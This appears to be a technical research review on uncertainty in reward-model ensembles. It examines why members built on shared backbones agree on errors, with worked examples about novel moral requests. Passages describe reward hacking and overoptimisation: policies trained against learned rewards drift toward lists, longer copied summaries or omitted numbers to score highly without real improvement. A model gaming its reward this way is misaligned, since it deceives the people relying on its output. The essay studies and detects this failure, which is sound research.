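The members' average squared error equals the squared error of their average plus the variance across them. In the example with five members and a correlation of 0.9, the expected values are $1 = 0.92 + 0.08$. (The variance is 0.08, not 0.1, because the identity divides by $K$ instead of $K-1$.) Only the variance can be measured without knowing the right answer. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues make a similar split for language models. They call the spread the visible portion of epistemic uncertainty, and the rest, which includes errors the members share, the invisible portion.

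A shared error doesn't necessarily ruin a detector. If the correlation were 0.9 on every case, the spread would always be about a third of the true error, and cases with larger errors would still tend to have more disagreement. Disagreement can mislead when the correlation is higher on novel cases. Suppose five members have $s^2 = 1$ and $\rho = 0.5$ on a familiar case, and $s^2 = 4$ and $\rho = 0.95$ on a novel one. The expected variance across members falls from 0.5 on the familiar case to 0.2 on the novel one, although the typical error of their average rises from 0.77 to 1.96. If the developer multiplied every spread by a constant measured on familiar cases, the novel case would still have the smaller spread.

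Members that share a backbone plausibly make more similar errors on unfamiliar cases than on familiar ones. On familiar topics, human judgements correct the tendencies the members took from the backbone, and much of the remaining error is individual. No judgement has corrected those tendencies on an unfamiliar case, such as a request to speak for a dead man, so the members may all follow them.

### What a frozen backbone leaves out

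The argument holds most strictly when several heads share one frozen backbone, because the heads receive only its embedding. If two inputs have the same embedding, each head gives both the same score, so any measure of disagreement among the heads is also the same for both. This is true regardless of how many heads there are, how large they are, or how they are trained. Even anchoring, as in *RewardUQ*, can't restore a distinction that the backbone has dropped.

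Two different requests rarely have exactly the same embedding, so suppose their embeddings are a distance $\varepsilon$ apart and no head changes its score by more than $L$ per unit of distance. Each member's scores on the two requests then differ by at most $L\varepsilon$, and so do the standard deviations across members (dividing by $K$). If the toast and the vote are 0.05 apart, $L$ is 2, and the standard deviation on the toast is 0.1, the standard deviation on the vote can't exceed 0.2, so a developer who set the threshold at 0.6 would miss the vote.

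In practice, the backbone probably preserves some of the difference between "toast" and "vote", and heads that start from different random weights can disagree about it. An ensemble with a frozen backbone can therefore still detect some novel cases, but only those whose novelty is clear enough in the embedding to affect the heads' outputs.

*Controllable Diversity in Normalization-Based Implicit Ensembles via Softmax-Temperature Modulation* (2026) puts the limit in terms of mutual information. Let $\theta$ be the parameters of the backbone, $\psi$ the parameters that vary between members, and $Y$ the outcome to predict. The chain rule gives

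$$I(Y; \theta, \psi \mid x) = I(Y; \theta \mid x) + I(Y; \psi \mid x, \theta).$$

The term $I(Y; \theta \mid x)$ is uncertainty about which backbone is right, and an ensemble built on one backbone cannot measure it. Suppose a developer pretrained two backbones from different seeds and put five heads on each. Every head on the first backbone gives a probability of 0.95 that a judge prefers casting the vote, and every head on the second gives 0.05. The ten members together have 0.71 bits of mutual information, all of it due to the backbones, so a developer who had trained only the first backbone would measure zero.

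A shared backbone should therefore do little harm when an image is merely corrupted, because the backbone still represents it, and much more harm when the image shows something the backbone cannot represent. The experiments in *Controllable Diversity in Normalization-Based Implicit Ensembles via Softmax-Temperature Modulation* confirmed both predictions on pretrained vision models.

*Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026) studies an ensemble that predicts how a robot will move. Its members are five small heads on one trunk, so they have 89% of their parameters in common. The spread of their predictions therefore cannot reflect uncertainty that the trunk doesn't already carry. The paper adds that spread reflects at most uncertainty about a model's parameters, so it cannot reveal model inadequacy, where no setting of the parameters would give the right answer. It is less clear how much harm the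 sharing did, because the independent members that the researchers used for comparison had 3.5 times as many parameters, and once capacity was equal, their remaining advantage was too small for the experiment to resolve.

Heads on one backbone can still disagree a lot. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) describes ten reward heads, each with 2,048 weights, on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma language model. On four parts of RewardBench, the variance of the raw rewards ranged from 3 to 14. Some of that variance may come from the arbitrary constants in each head's scores. Even if none does, the heads all take the same embedding as input, so they can disagree widely on some inputs and still share large errors on others.

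Adding similar heads is a poor remedy for shared errors. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) studies models that make predictions through human-readable concepts. In its tests, five heads with varied settings gave a better signal of epistemic uncertainty than 15 with identical settings, whose predictions converged.

The strict argument does not apply to full fine-tuning, because each member can change its own copy of the backbone. A weaker version still applies if training changes the parameters so little that the linear approximation behind weight averaging holds. The gradient of the score at the shared starting point then acts as a shared embedding. After training, each member gives nearly the same score to two requests whose starting scores and gradients were nearly the same. This is only approximate, because members usually start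 with different random heads, which makes their gradients differ. Experiments are needed to determine whether the remaining diversity is enough, as *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* also stresses. It warns that highly correlated members produce narrow uncertainty estimates even when their shared prediction is inaccurate.

### Gleave and Irving's test on summaries

Gleave and Irving ran the first careful test of this on language reward models. For each member, they copied a pretrained language model with 117 million to 1.3 billion parameters, replaced its last layer with a randomly initialized one, and fine-tuned the whole network on comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. Each member trained on a random half of the comparisons, with every comparison in that half counted twice.

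The researchers first used disagreement to choose which comparisons to learn from. At each step, a program drew 16 comparisons at random and revealed the human label for the one it rated most informative, until it had 4,096 labels. One version picked the comparison with the highest variance across members. Another followed the scores of a randomly chosen member, and a third used no ensemble and picked the comparison a single model was least confident about. None of the three did better than random choice over five training seeds.

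That result might mean that disagreement is a poor guide to the model's errors, or that the comparisons are all about equally informative, in which case no method could beat chance by much. To tell these explanations apart, the researchers trained one reward model on all the human data and treated it as an oracle. They trained ensembles on labels drawn from the oracle's predictions, so they knew the exact probability each ensemble should learn. They could then check whether an ensemble's members disagreed most where its prediction was furthest from the oracle's.

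The rank correlation between disagreement and error ranged from 0.25 with three members to 0.36 with 42. A correlation of 0.36 explains about 13% of the variance. If the two quantities roughly follow a joint normal distribution after rescaling, then for two random comparisons, the one with more disagreement has the larger error about 62% of the time at a correlation of 0.36 and 58% at 0.25, compared with 50% by chance.

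Some of the gain from increasing the ensemble from 3 members to 42 may come from a less noisy estimate of the spread. Resampling the data also seemed to help slightly, but the difference was not statistically significant. Extrapolating from their results, Gleave and Irving suggest that an ensemble of thousands of models might be good enough. Adding models would help only if the missing information lay in the members' individual errors and not in the errors they share.

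The ensembles' average predictions were well calibrated throughout, but an ensemble can be well calibrated and still have poor disagreement scores. A model that gave its higher-ranked option a 65% chance in every comparison and was right 65% of the time would be perfectly calibrated, yet its confidence would be the same whether it was right or wrong. Good calibration on familiar moral questions is therefore no evidence that an ensemble will flag unfamiliar ones.

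The test slightly understates the ensemble's errors because the oracle was itself a reward model. If the oracle and the ensemble made the same mistake, the test counted it as correct.

Gleave and Irving conjectured that members make the same errors because they share a pretrained model. In their view, a member has to stay close to the pretrained model to benefit from what that model has learned, but members that stay close to the same model resemble each other. Gleave and Irving did not compare these members with ones built from different pretrained models, and they tested only one fairly narrow task.

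### Five pretraining seeds and five fine-tuning seeds

Eisenstein and colleagues supplied the missing comparison with their pretrained versions of T5, each fine-tuned with five seeds. Their design makes it possible to split the shared error further. For pretraining seed $i$ and fine-tuning seed $j$, write the error as

$$e_{ij} = g + p_i + f_{ij}.$$

All the models share $g$, only models from the same pretraining run share $p_i$, and $f_{ij}$ belongs to one model. When the developer measures disagreement, both $g$ and $p_i$ cancel in a finetune ensemble, but only $g$ cancels in a pretrain ensemble. Suppose the three parts have variances of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, invented to match the correlation of 0.9 used above.

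| Five members | Finetune ensemble | Pretrain ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between members' errors | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Expected variance across members | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Expected squared error of the average | 0.92 | 0.68 |

The experiments found that pretrain ensembles disagree more and have a better average, as they should if Gleave and Irving were right. The ensembles still made some mistakes unanimously, as expected if $g$ is large.

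The choice of seed hardly affected accuracy on familiar data. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts, answering as a helpful assistant, and judging whether a summary is faithful to a news article. For the largest models, average accuracy was 71.4% on Reddit summaries and 69.2% on the assistant task. The standard deviation across the 25 models for each task and size was never more than 1.2 percentage points, so the models looked interchangeable by this measure.

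They differed once the researchers used them to select answers. In best-of-$n$ selection, a language model writes $n$ answers and a reward model picks the one with the highest score. Given 64 summaries of the same post, two 3-billion-parameter reward models from the same pretraining run picked the same one 43% of the time. Two from different runs did so 26% of the time. (Chance would be 1.6%.)

Reward models gave the summaries they chose an average score of 2.88. Other models from the same pretraining run gave those summaries 2.63, and models from different runs gave them 2.35. Models from the same run therefore shared about half of the choosing model's 0.53-point excess over models from different runs. In an ensemble of finetunes from one pretraining run, this shared excess looks like independent confirmation of the score.

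The next table shows how often a larger reward model scored the chosen answer higher than one from the original language model. Each ensemble has five 3-billion-parameter members and selects answers by average score.

| Reward used for selection | Summaries, best of 64 | Dialogue, best of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| One reward model | 85.3% | 77.9% |
| Finetune ensemble | 87.3% | 80.5% |
| Pretrain ensemble | 90.0% | 81.6% |

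On summaries, the finetune ensemble removed about 14% of a single model's losses and the pretrain ensemble about 32%. The larger reward model was trained on the same preference data, so it might have shared some of the ensembles' errors. The researchers therefore also used PaLM 2, a Google language model that had not seen those data, and it too rated the ensembles above single models on both tasks. Pretrain ensembles were significantly better than finetune ensembles on summaries but not on dialogue.

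These win rates measure the quality of the average score, which ignores the spread, so they don't measure how well disagreement predicts errors. The evidence that pretraining seeds increase disagreement comes from the comparisons of choices and scores. The experiment didn't test how many bad answers a disagreement threshold would catch.

Reinforcement learning widened the gap because it moves a language model further from its original behaviour than selection does. The researchers trained dialogue models against 220-million-parameter reward models, with a penalty for drifting from the original model. Halving one setting of that penalty lowered the reward, as measured by the larger model, from 1.03 to −0.35 for single reward models, from 1.50 to 0.04 for finetune ensembles and from 1.75 to 1.22 for pretrain ensembles. Even the pretrain ensembles were overoptimised, meaning that training against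 the learned reward went so far that it reduced quality as measured by the larger model.

### Errors that survived separate pretraining

Eisenstein and colleagues then looked for patterns that language models picked up when trained against pretrain ensembles. On dialogue, the share of answers formatted as lists rose to about 50%, both for the ensemble and for three of its five members. In the human preference data, lists made up about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers. The judges had no preference for lists that a simple count could detect, yet separately pretrained reward models learned to score lists higher.

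On Reddit summaries, the language model's outputs doubled in length, and so did the longest passage they copied from the post. Judges had preferred slightly longer summaries and a little more copying, and training greatly exaggerated both. When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers. A summary with fewer claims has fewer chances to be wrong, so every reward model could learn to favor such summaries. Ensembles helped little on that task, and pretrain and finetune ensembles did about equally well.

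These habits belong to $g$ in the notation above, so changing the seed can't remove them. The models shared an architecture, a source of pretraining text and the same human comparisons, and the experiment doesn't show which of these caused which habit. The slight preference for length was visible in the human data, and any model trained on those data might exaggerate it. Using different model families could reduce errors due to architecture and pretraining text, but not those due to bias in the human judgements.

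Eisenstein and colleagues conclude that ensembles reduce the problem but don't eliminate it. Coste and colleagues (2023), using artificial labels, had reached a more favourable conclusion.

### Confident agreement far from the data

They attribute the shared habits to ensembles underestimating uncertainty far from the training data, though ensembles estimate it well near the decision boundary, where a judge could decide either way. As training continues, the language model's answers move into regions where all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

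Distance alone can hide disagreement. Suppose three reward models have each learned that judges prefer the more comforting of two answers. For each unit of extra comfort, they add 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2 to the margin, respectively. In the training data, answers to bereaved people differ by about one unit. An answer that lets a bereaved family hear from their father again might be five units more comforting than one that declines.

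| Extra comfort | Margins | Probabilities | Spread of margins | Spread of probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 0.8, 1.0, 1.2 | 0.69, 0.73, 0.77 | 0.2 | 0.039 |
| 5 units | 4.0, 5.0, 6.0 | 0.982, 0.993, 0.998 | 1.0 | 0.008 |

The models have learned nothing about answers this comforting, but their predictions are now almost certain. Judges might well prefer the answer that declines, because it does not invent a dead man's approval. The spread of the probabilities has fallen to a fifth of its earlier value, while the spread of the margins has grown fivefold, so a developer worried about such cases should monitor the margins as well. This helps only if the models' slopes differ. If all three models had learned a slope of 1.0 from the same backbone, both spreads would be zero at any distance.

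Monte Carlo dropout may have the same weakness, according to Eisenstein and colleagues, since it doesn't measure distance from the training data either.

### Does the pattern hold for newer models?

The models in these experiments are small and old. No one appears to have repeated the comparison of pretraining seeds on a recent reward model, probably because pretraining five large models is expensive.

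The most thorough recent evidence on shared backbones comes from image classifiers. In *probly*, Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) compared 23 ways of estimating uncertainty. One method puts ten linear heads on a single backbone, and another trains ten full networks. The table gives the AUROC for telling familiar images from unfamiliar ones, either similar to the training classes ("near") or clearly different ("far"). The row for a single network uses that network's own uncertainty, because there are no other members to disagree with it.

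| Method | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 87% | 91% | 78% | 78% |
| Ten heads on one backbone | 50% | 50% | 68% | 73% |
| Ten full networks | 90% | 93% | 78% | 82% |

On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, disagreement among the heads was useless for detecting unfamiliar images. Other ways of measuring disagreement raised the AUROC to 54% at most, where 50% is chance. Yet the same heads did as well as the single network on a more common test, in which the system declines to classify the images with the highest uncertainty. That test used total uncertainty, which includes the uncertainty within each head's own prediction. A developer who ran only that test would not have discovered that the heads' disagreement could barely distinguish unfamiliar images from familiar ones.

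On ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs, the heads did better, but unevenly. They detected pictures of textures almost as well as ten full networks did, with an AUROC of 81.5% compared with 82.5%. On classes chosen for their resemblance to the training classes, the heads scored 55.9% and the full networks 71.7%. This fits the argument about embeddings, since the backbone places look-alikes close to familiar inputs. But the heads scored 80.3% on another set of images similar to the training classes, which fits the argument less well.

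The ten full networks for ImageNet started from one pretrained network and differed only through randomness in fine-tuning, like the members of a finetune ensemble of reward models. Together they were barely better than a single network on near images (78.3% compared with 77.7%) but four points better on far ones. On CIFAR-10, where each network started from its own random weights, ensembling gained about three points on near images and less than two on far ones. The datasets and architectures also differ, so the contrast is only suggestive. The ImageNet result does show that members with a common start can still disagree usefully about plainly strange inputs.

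Hofman and colleagues also tested ensembles on images that several people had labelled, treating the distribution of votes as the right answer. Ten networks made from the same pretrained network each predicted this distribution. The researchers could match the real votes with a weighted average of the ten predictions for only 3% of microscope images of mouse bone, 27% of medical scans and 23% of artificial shapes. On the bone images, the members' probabilities for a class spanned about 0.12 on average, while the ensemble's average prediction put about 0.22 of the probability on the wrong classes. Some of the mismatch comes from the small number of votes per image. A similar failure on contested moral cases would mean that all members misjudged how divided people are.

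Larger language models may have less of this problem. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that, as models grow, the spread of an ensemble's predictions captures a larger share of its total uncertainty, because the spread shrinks more slowly than the uncertainty it misses. Their estimate depends on how well a perfect model could do, which nobody knows exactly, and it concerns language modelling, not human preferences.

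The T5 results weakly suggest the same thing. Two reward models with 220 million parameters agreed on the best of 64 summaries 59% of the time if they came from the same pretraining run and 30% of the time if they came from different runs. At 3 billion parameters the figures were 43% and 26%, so the gap shrank from 29 points to 17. It also shrank on dialogue. But the difference between the scores that same-run and different-run models gave the chosen summaries did not shrink consistently, and Eisenstein and colleagues stress that it does not disappear with scale.

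### From summaries to moral cases

Experiments on summaries and dialogue show that reward models fine-tuned from one backbone are less diverse than models pretrained from different seeds, and that separately pretrained models still share some errors. These results suggest that five reward models would agree on a wrong answer about the dead father's vote, but no published experiment appears to have measured how strongly reward models' errors correlate on unfamiliar moral questions.

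The inference could be too pessimistic. The shared habits that Eisenstein and colleagues found appeared under optimisation, which searches for answers that the whole ensemble overrates. A family that asks for a vote isn't searching for such answers, so shared errors may be less common among ordinary requests. Length and lists are also easy for any model to pick up. Reward models may learn subtler moral features less uniformly, and so disagree about them more.

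It could also be too optimistic. The text shows whether an answer is a list, but whether a program's words count as a dead man's decision depends on facts about authority and consent that the request may not mention. All five members may fail to account for those facts, even if the developer pretrained them separately.

A developer can measure the correlation directly, at the price of collecting judgements on topics held out of training. For each held-out case, let $v$ be the share of judges who prefer the first answer and $q_k$ the probability from member $k$. The error of member $k$ is $e_k = q_k - v$, and

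$$\hat\rho = \frac{\text{average of } e_j e_k \text{ over cases and pairs of different members}}{\text{average of } e_k^2 \text{ over cases and members}}$$

estimates how much of the error the members share. It includes any bias common to all of them, which is the part that matters here.

With few judges per case, members' errors look more correlated than they are. All the errors are measured against the same vote share, so chance variation in the votes looks like a shared error. With $n$ judges and a true share of $p$, this variation adds about $p(1-p)/n$ to both the average product of two members' errors and the average squared error. Suppose these averages are 0.09 and 0.10, for an apparent correlation of 0.9, and opinion is evenly divided. With 25 judges per case, subtracting the extra 0.01 from both gives a correlation of 0.89. With five judges, the extra is 0.05 and the corrected correlation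 is 0.80.

The developer should calculate this correlation separately for familiar and held-out topics. If it is about the same for both, disagreement still ranks cases usefully, even though it understates the errors. If it is much higher for the held-out topics, low disagreement there is weak evidence that the members are right. A small first version of this test could use the pretrained versions of T5, with finetune and pretrain ensembles trained on the same moral comparisons.

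## Adding other base models and other signals of novelty

Reward models built from separately pretrained versions of T5 still shared some errors. A developer can go further by building ensemble members from different model families, such as Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen. These members disagree about some values that members from a single family agree on. But they also disagree about familiar cases, and language models from different companies still make many of the same mistakes.

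### Values that come with the backbone

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) compared ten leading open reward models, six built from Llama and four from Gemma, in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*. They wrote 54 prompts like "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", half asking for the best thing and half for the worst. A reward model can score any answer, so they could rank every word on a list by its score. They took their lists from dictionaries that psychologists use to measure values in text. One dictionary covers agency, meaning the pursuit of individual goals ("success", "freedom"), and communion, meaning relationships with other people ("love", "family").

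On prompts for the best thing, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed on prompts for the worst thing. The two families' averages differed by 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations (Cohen's *d*). If the ranks are normally distributed, a random draw from the family with the higher average is higher than one from the other family only about 61% of the time, so the families overlap a good deal.

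The difference is clearer among each model's ten highest-scoring words, which matter most because training pushes a language model towards high scores. For the Gemma-based models, an average of five of these words concerned communion and none concerned agency. For the Llama-based models, the averages were 3.7 and 2.3.

A second dictionary covers five moral foundations. On prompts about the best thing, the Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher, and the Gemma-based models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. On prompts about the worst thing, only the result for care clearly reversed. For authority, loyalty and sanctity, the same family ranked the words higher on both kinds of prompt, so it may score them higher whatever the question. The evidence for a difference in values is therefore strongest for agency, communion and care.

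The split between agency and communion begins before any reward training. Christian and colleagues found it in the probabilities that the underlying language models gave to agency and communion words, both before and after instruction tuning. They also found that in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models of many sizes, Llama favoured "Freedom" over "Love" relative to Gemma, and the gap tended to grow with model size.

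To test whether training on human judgements removes the difference, the researchers trained small reward models from both families on the same data with the same settings. On a set of about 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed for roughly the first third of training and then stopped narrowing. On a second dataset, they used between 13,000 and 106,000 comparisons, and the gap closed at about 100,000. A Qwen-based reward model favoured communion even more than the Gemma-based one, and its gap with the other families had not closed after 100,000 comparisons.

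Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models from another research group still differed a lot after training on more than 630,000 comparisons. But that group's training method also preserves the base model's ability to generate text, which may have preserved its biases. With ordinary training, that many comparisons might be enough to remove the differences.

All these tests use one-word answers, and the controlled runs use backbones with only 2 or 3 billion parameters. The differences could be larger or smaller in full answers to moral questions. Still, a developer with 20,000 moral comparisons should expect the choice of backbone to affect the scores.

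### Useful disagreement and false alarms

In the case of the dead father's will, one answer approves the change and pleases the family, while the other leaves the decision with the man who made the will. If five Llama-based ensemble members all favour individual choice, they may agree on the second answer because of their shared base model and not because of any human judgement. Gemma-based members might favour the first. An ensemble with both kinds would then disagree, showing the developer that the answer depended on the base model. The chance to expose this dependence is the main reason to mix model families, though nobody appears to have tested it on full moral answers.

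The same leanings cause disagreement about familiar cases. Suppose a daughter asks whether to take a job abroad or stay near her widowed mother, and people have judged hundreds of such questions. Suppose also that the margins of members from the same model family have a standard deviation of 0.3 on these questions and 0.6 on novel ones. If Llama-based members' margins are one point higher than Gemma-based members' whenever one answer favours independence and the other favours family ties, that gap adds 0.3 to the expected variance with three Llama-based members and two Gemma-based ones.

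| Ensemble | Typical spread, familiar case | Typical spread, novel case | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five members from one family | 0.30 | 0.60 | 2.0 |
| Three Llama-based and two Gemma-based | 0.62 | 0.81 | 1.3 |

A threshold of 0.5 separates typical familiar cases from typical novel ones in the first ensemble. In the second, typical cases of both kinds exceed it. Raising the threshold to 0.7 would separate them again, but would leave much less room for cases to vary.

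If the gap between families is about the same size on all questions of this type, the developer can measure it on familiar cases and subtract it before calculating the spread. More preference data would also shrink the gap. Ideally, the families would converge on topics the data cover and still disagree on others, making their disagreement a good sign of novelty. Christian and colleagues' results don't show whether this happens. Their comparisons were general, and if 100,000 of them make the families converge even on questions no judge considered, the useful disagreement will disappear along with the false alarms.

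Mixing backbones can also make the combined score more accurate. *BaseReward* (2025), a study of reward models for text and images, used backbones from the Qwen and InternVL families. Making the ensemble more varied raised its average score on text benchmarks from 80.7 to 82.7. The ensemble improved at choosing the better answer, but this doesn't establish that disagreement among its members identifies unfamiliar inputs.

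### Mistakes that different companies' models share

A mixed ensemble can detect an error only if at least one model family avoids it. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tests how often language models pick the same wrong answer, using multiple-choice results from two public leaderboards.

| | Hugging Face leaderboard | Helm leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
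| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Average agreement when both models are wrong | 42% | 60% |
| Agreement if both chose a wrong answer at random | 13% | 33% |

On the Hugging Face leaderboard, agreement was 6.6 percentage points higher for pairs of models from the same company and 7.6 points higher for pairs with the same architecture, after adjusting for other features. Both effects are modest compared with the overall level of agreement. More accurate models also agreed more often on their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. A developer who picks the best reward model from each of five families may therefore get less variety than they expect.

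Moral judgements have more in common with a third test, in which 20 language models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions. Each model's error was the difference between its rating and a human one. For models of average accuracy from different companies, these errors had a correlation of about 0.65. Some of this correlation may come from noise in the human ratings, which shifts every model's measured error in the same direction.

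In an earlier and smaller analysis, *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, Bradley (2024) found that every pair of 37 language models shared wrong answers more often than chance would predict. On seven questions, at least 36 of the models chose the same answer that was marked wrong. For six of those questions, the answer key was wrong or there was more than one correct answer. So when every member of a moral ensemble disagrees with the recorded majority, the developer should check the case before counting it as a shared error.

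Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for a way to predict which models fail together. They collected answers from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how much one model's text helps a file compressor shorten another's. If $C(x)$ is the compressed size of text $x$, and $xy$ is the two texts joined together, the distance is

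$$\frac{C(xy) - \min\{C(x), C(y)\}}{\max\{C(x), C(y)\}}.$$

For two answers that compress to 100 bytes each, the distance is 0.3 if they compress to 130 bytes together and 0.8 if they compress to 180. The raw distance partly reflects which characters each model uses, so the researchers repeated the measurement with the bytes in random order and kept only the part of the distance that the shuffled text did not explain.

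Pairs of models with a greater remaining distance shared fewer failures across ten separate benchmarks. After controlling for accuracy and similarity of meaning, the rank correlation was −0.216, with a 95% interval from −0.309 to −0.122. The correlation was negative on all ten benchmarks, but the individual intervals excluded zero on only four. Differences in meaning had no clear relation to shared failure after controlling for accuracy, so two models that give different-sounding advice are not necessarily independent.

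A correlation of −0.216 accounts for only about 5% of the variation in ranks. The method could help a developer shortlist base models before paying to train reward models from them, but Tieman and Markou do not establish whether choosing distant models improves an ensemble.

These studies mostly concern questions with a correct answer, so they don't measure shared moral errors, but there are two reasons to expect such errors. First, companies draw much of their pretraining text from the same public web. If people there seldom discuss whether a program can vote on behalf of a dead man, no model family will have much to learn from, and if one view dominates the discussion, every family may absorb it. Second, Kim and colleagues cite research suggesting that different language models develop similar internal representations. Two families may therefore both represent a toast in the father's voice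 as similar to his vote at the company meeting.

The second reason is that reward models can share preference data. Eight of the ten reward models that Christian and colleagues compared came from three developers, and their controlled runs show that training on the same comparisons makes model families more similar. Members from every family can therefore learn the same bias from the judges.

### Distance from the training data

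A developer can also use a single model to measure how far a new case is from the training data, whether or not the ensemble members agree about it. The simplest version averages the embeddings of some training examples and calculates the cosine distance between that average and the new case's embedding. The distance is 0 if the two point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles.

*Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that this distance and ensemble disagreement can move in opposite directions. The study scored answers from language models trained under a stronger or weaker pull towards their original behaviour. As the pull grew stronger, the answers moved closer to the centre of the reward model's training data, yet the ensemble's uncertainty rose at every step. The centre is a single average, so an answer can lie near it and still be unlike any actual training example. But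 the result suggests that neither signal can replace the other.

Mahalanobis distance takes the spread of the data into account. With mean embedding $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, its square is

$$D^2 = (z - \mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z - \mu).$$

Suppose an embedding has two uncorrelated coordinates, with standard deviations of 2 and 0.5. An answer two units from the mean on the first coordinate has a Mahalanobis distance of 1, while an answer two units from the mean on the second has a distance of 4. If the embeddings follow a normal distribution, 61% of ordinary answers have a distance of at least 1, but only 0.03% have a distance of at least 4.

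Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, use this distance to detect reward hacking, in which a language model gets high scores without giving better answers. They flag an answer whose probability on this calculation is below a limit such as 1%. Across four language models and 15 datasets, the answers that GPT-4 identified as reward hacking were outliers.

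That is one of the more extensive tests of a distance score on reward models, but the researchers measured distance from the language model's answers before reinforcement learning, so the score detects changes during training. To find unfamiliar moral questions, a developer would have to measure distance from the judged comparisons instead.

Their reward model may also be a poor choice for this purpose, because they train it to discard information that doesn't help predict human preferences. This removes distractions such as length. If no judgement in the training data depended on whether the person being imitated was alive, training could discard that fact too.

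Another option is to train a classifier to recognise unfamiliar inputs. *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation* (2025) describes one built on a frozen reward model with 7 billion parameters. It was trained on synthetic examples and was about as accurate as a version trained on real ones. It was meant to catch whole categories that the reward model performed badly on, such as reasoning questions for a model that is good at chat. A developer could similarly generate synthetic cases about obligations to the dead, but would have to think of the topic first.

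### The Bayesian linear head

The Bayesian linear head, which did best in most of the settings that *RewardUQ* compared, gives an uncertainty that depends on which differences between answers the judges have considered. The score is $\theta \cdot z$, the weights times the embedding, as in any linear head. Before training, the developer assumes that each weight follows a normal distribution with mean zero and variance $1/\lambda$. Training finds the most probable weights, and the Laplace approximation then describes the remaining uncertainty by a normal distribution centred on them, with covariance $H^{-1}$. In the version that *RewardUQ* tests,

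$$H = \lambda I + \sum_i \Delta_i \Delta_i^\top, \qquad u(z) = \sqrt{z^\top H^{-1} z},$$

where $\Delta_i$ is the difference between the embeddings of the two answers in training comparison $i$. The full approximation multiplies each term in the sum by $q_i(1-q_i)$, where $q_i$ is the predicted probability that the judge prefers the first answer. *RewardUQ* omits this factor so that the developer can update $H$ cheaply as new comparisons arrive. The factor is never more than 0.25, so omitting it makes the uncertainty too small unless the developer rescales it.

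The developer gets the uncertainty of a choice between two answers by replacing $z$ with the difference $\Delta$ between their embeddings. Whatever the answers have in common cancels out, as it does with margins. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) similarly applies the full formula to the difference between an answer's embedding and an average embedding.

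A two-number embedding shows how this works. Let the first number be 1 if an answer impersonates somebody and the second be 1 if it deceives somebody. In all 99 training comparisons, one answer does both and the other does neither, so each $\Delta_i$ is $(1,1)$ or its negative. With $\lambda = 1$,

$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 100 & 99 \\ 99 & 100 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad H^{-1} = \frac{1}{199}\begin{pmatrix} 100 & -99 \\ -99 & 100 \end{pmatrix}.$$

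For another comparison of the same kind, the uncertainty is $\sqrt{2/199} \approx 0.10$. In the case of the will, the answer that speaks as the father impersonates him but deceives nobody in the conversation, so $\Delta$ is $(1,0)$ and the uncertainty is $\sqrt{100/199} \approx 0.71$. The data include many examples of both impersonation and deception, but we can't tell from them which of the two the judges disliked. The next table shows how more judgements would affect the uncertainty.

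| Training comparisons | Uncertainty, impersonation that deceives | Uncertainty, impersonation that deceives nobody |
|---|---|---|
| 99 with $\Delta = (1,1)$ | 0.10 | 0.71 |
| 198 with $\Delta = (1,1)$ | 0.07 | 0.71 |
| 99 with $\Delta = (1,1)$ and 10 with $\Delta = (1,0)$ | 0.10 | 0.29 |

Doubling the number of comparisons of the old kind barely reduces the uncertainty about the unfamiliar case, while adding ten of the right kind cuts it by more than half. The formula doesn't depend on how the judges voted, so the developer can calculate the effect of a new comparison before asking anyone to judge it.

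The head's uncertainty also falls more slowly than the spread of an anchored ensemble. Where the evidence is 99 times as strong as the prior, the uncertainty falls to a tenth of its original value, while the spread of anchored heads trained on the same comparisons falls to a hundredth. The anchored heads all learn from the same votes, so their spread doesn't reflect the chance of the judges voting differently.

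The calculation also takes only one pass through the backbone. For an embedding of 4,096 numbers, it adds about 17 million multiplications, which is very little compared with running a backbone with 7 billion parameters.

*Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (Zhang, Ton and colleagues, 2024) uses a closely related formula. It builds the matrix from the embeddings of individual answers instead of the differences between them, so the uncertainty is low for answers that resemble the training answers and high for others. In an artificial setting where the true rewards were known, this uncertainty tracked the gap between the learned and true rewards. Like the tests of distance scores, this test did not compare familiar moral topics with unfamiliar ones.

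### What the embedding leaves out

Suppose the ten extra comparisons in the last row of the table were about toasts in the late father's voice. The two-number embedding records impersonation and deception, but not whether the words would count as a decision, so the father's vote has the same $\Delta$ as a toast. The Bayesian head therefore gives both an uncertainty of 0.29. The toast comparisons have made the model more confident about the vote, even though nobody judged that case.

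If the embedding had a third number for decisions on behalf of the dead, and the answers in the training comparisons never differed on it, the uncertainty for the vote would be 1.04 and the formula would work as intended. The formula fails with two numbers only because of the backbone. Distance scores fail in the same way, because two inputs with the same embedding are the same distance from everything else.

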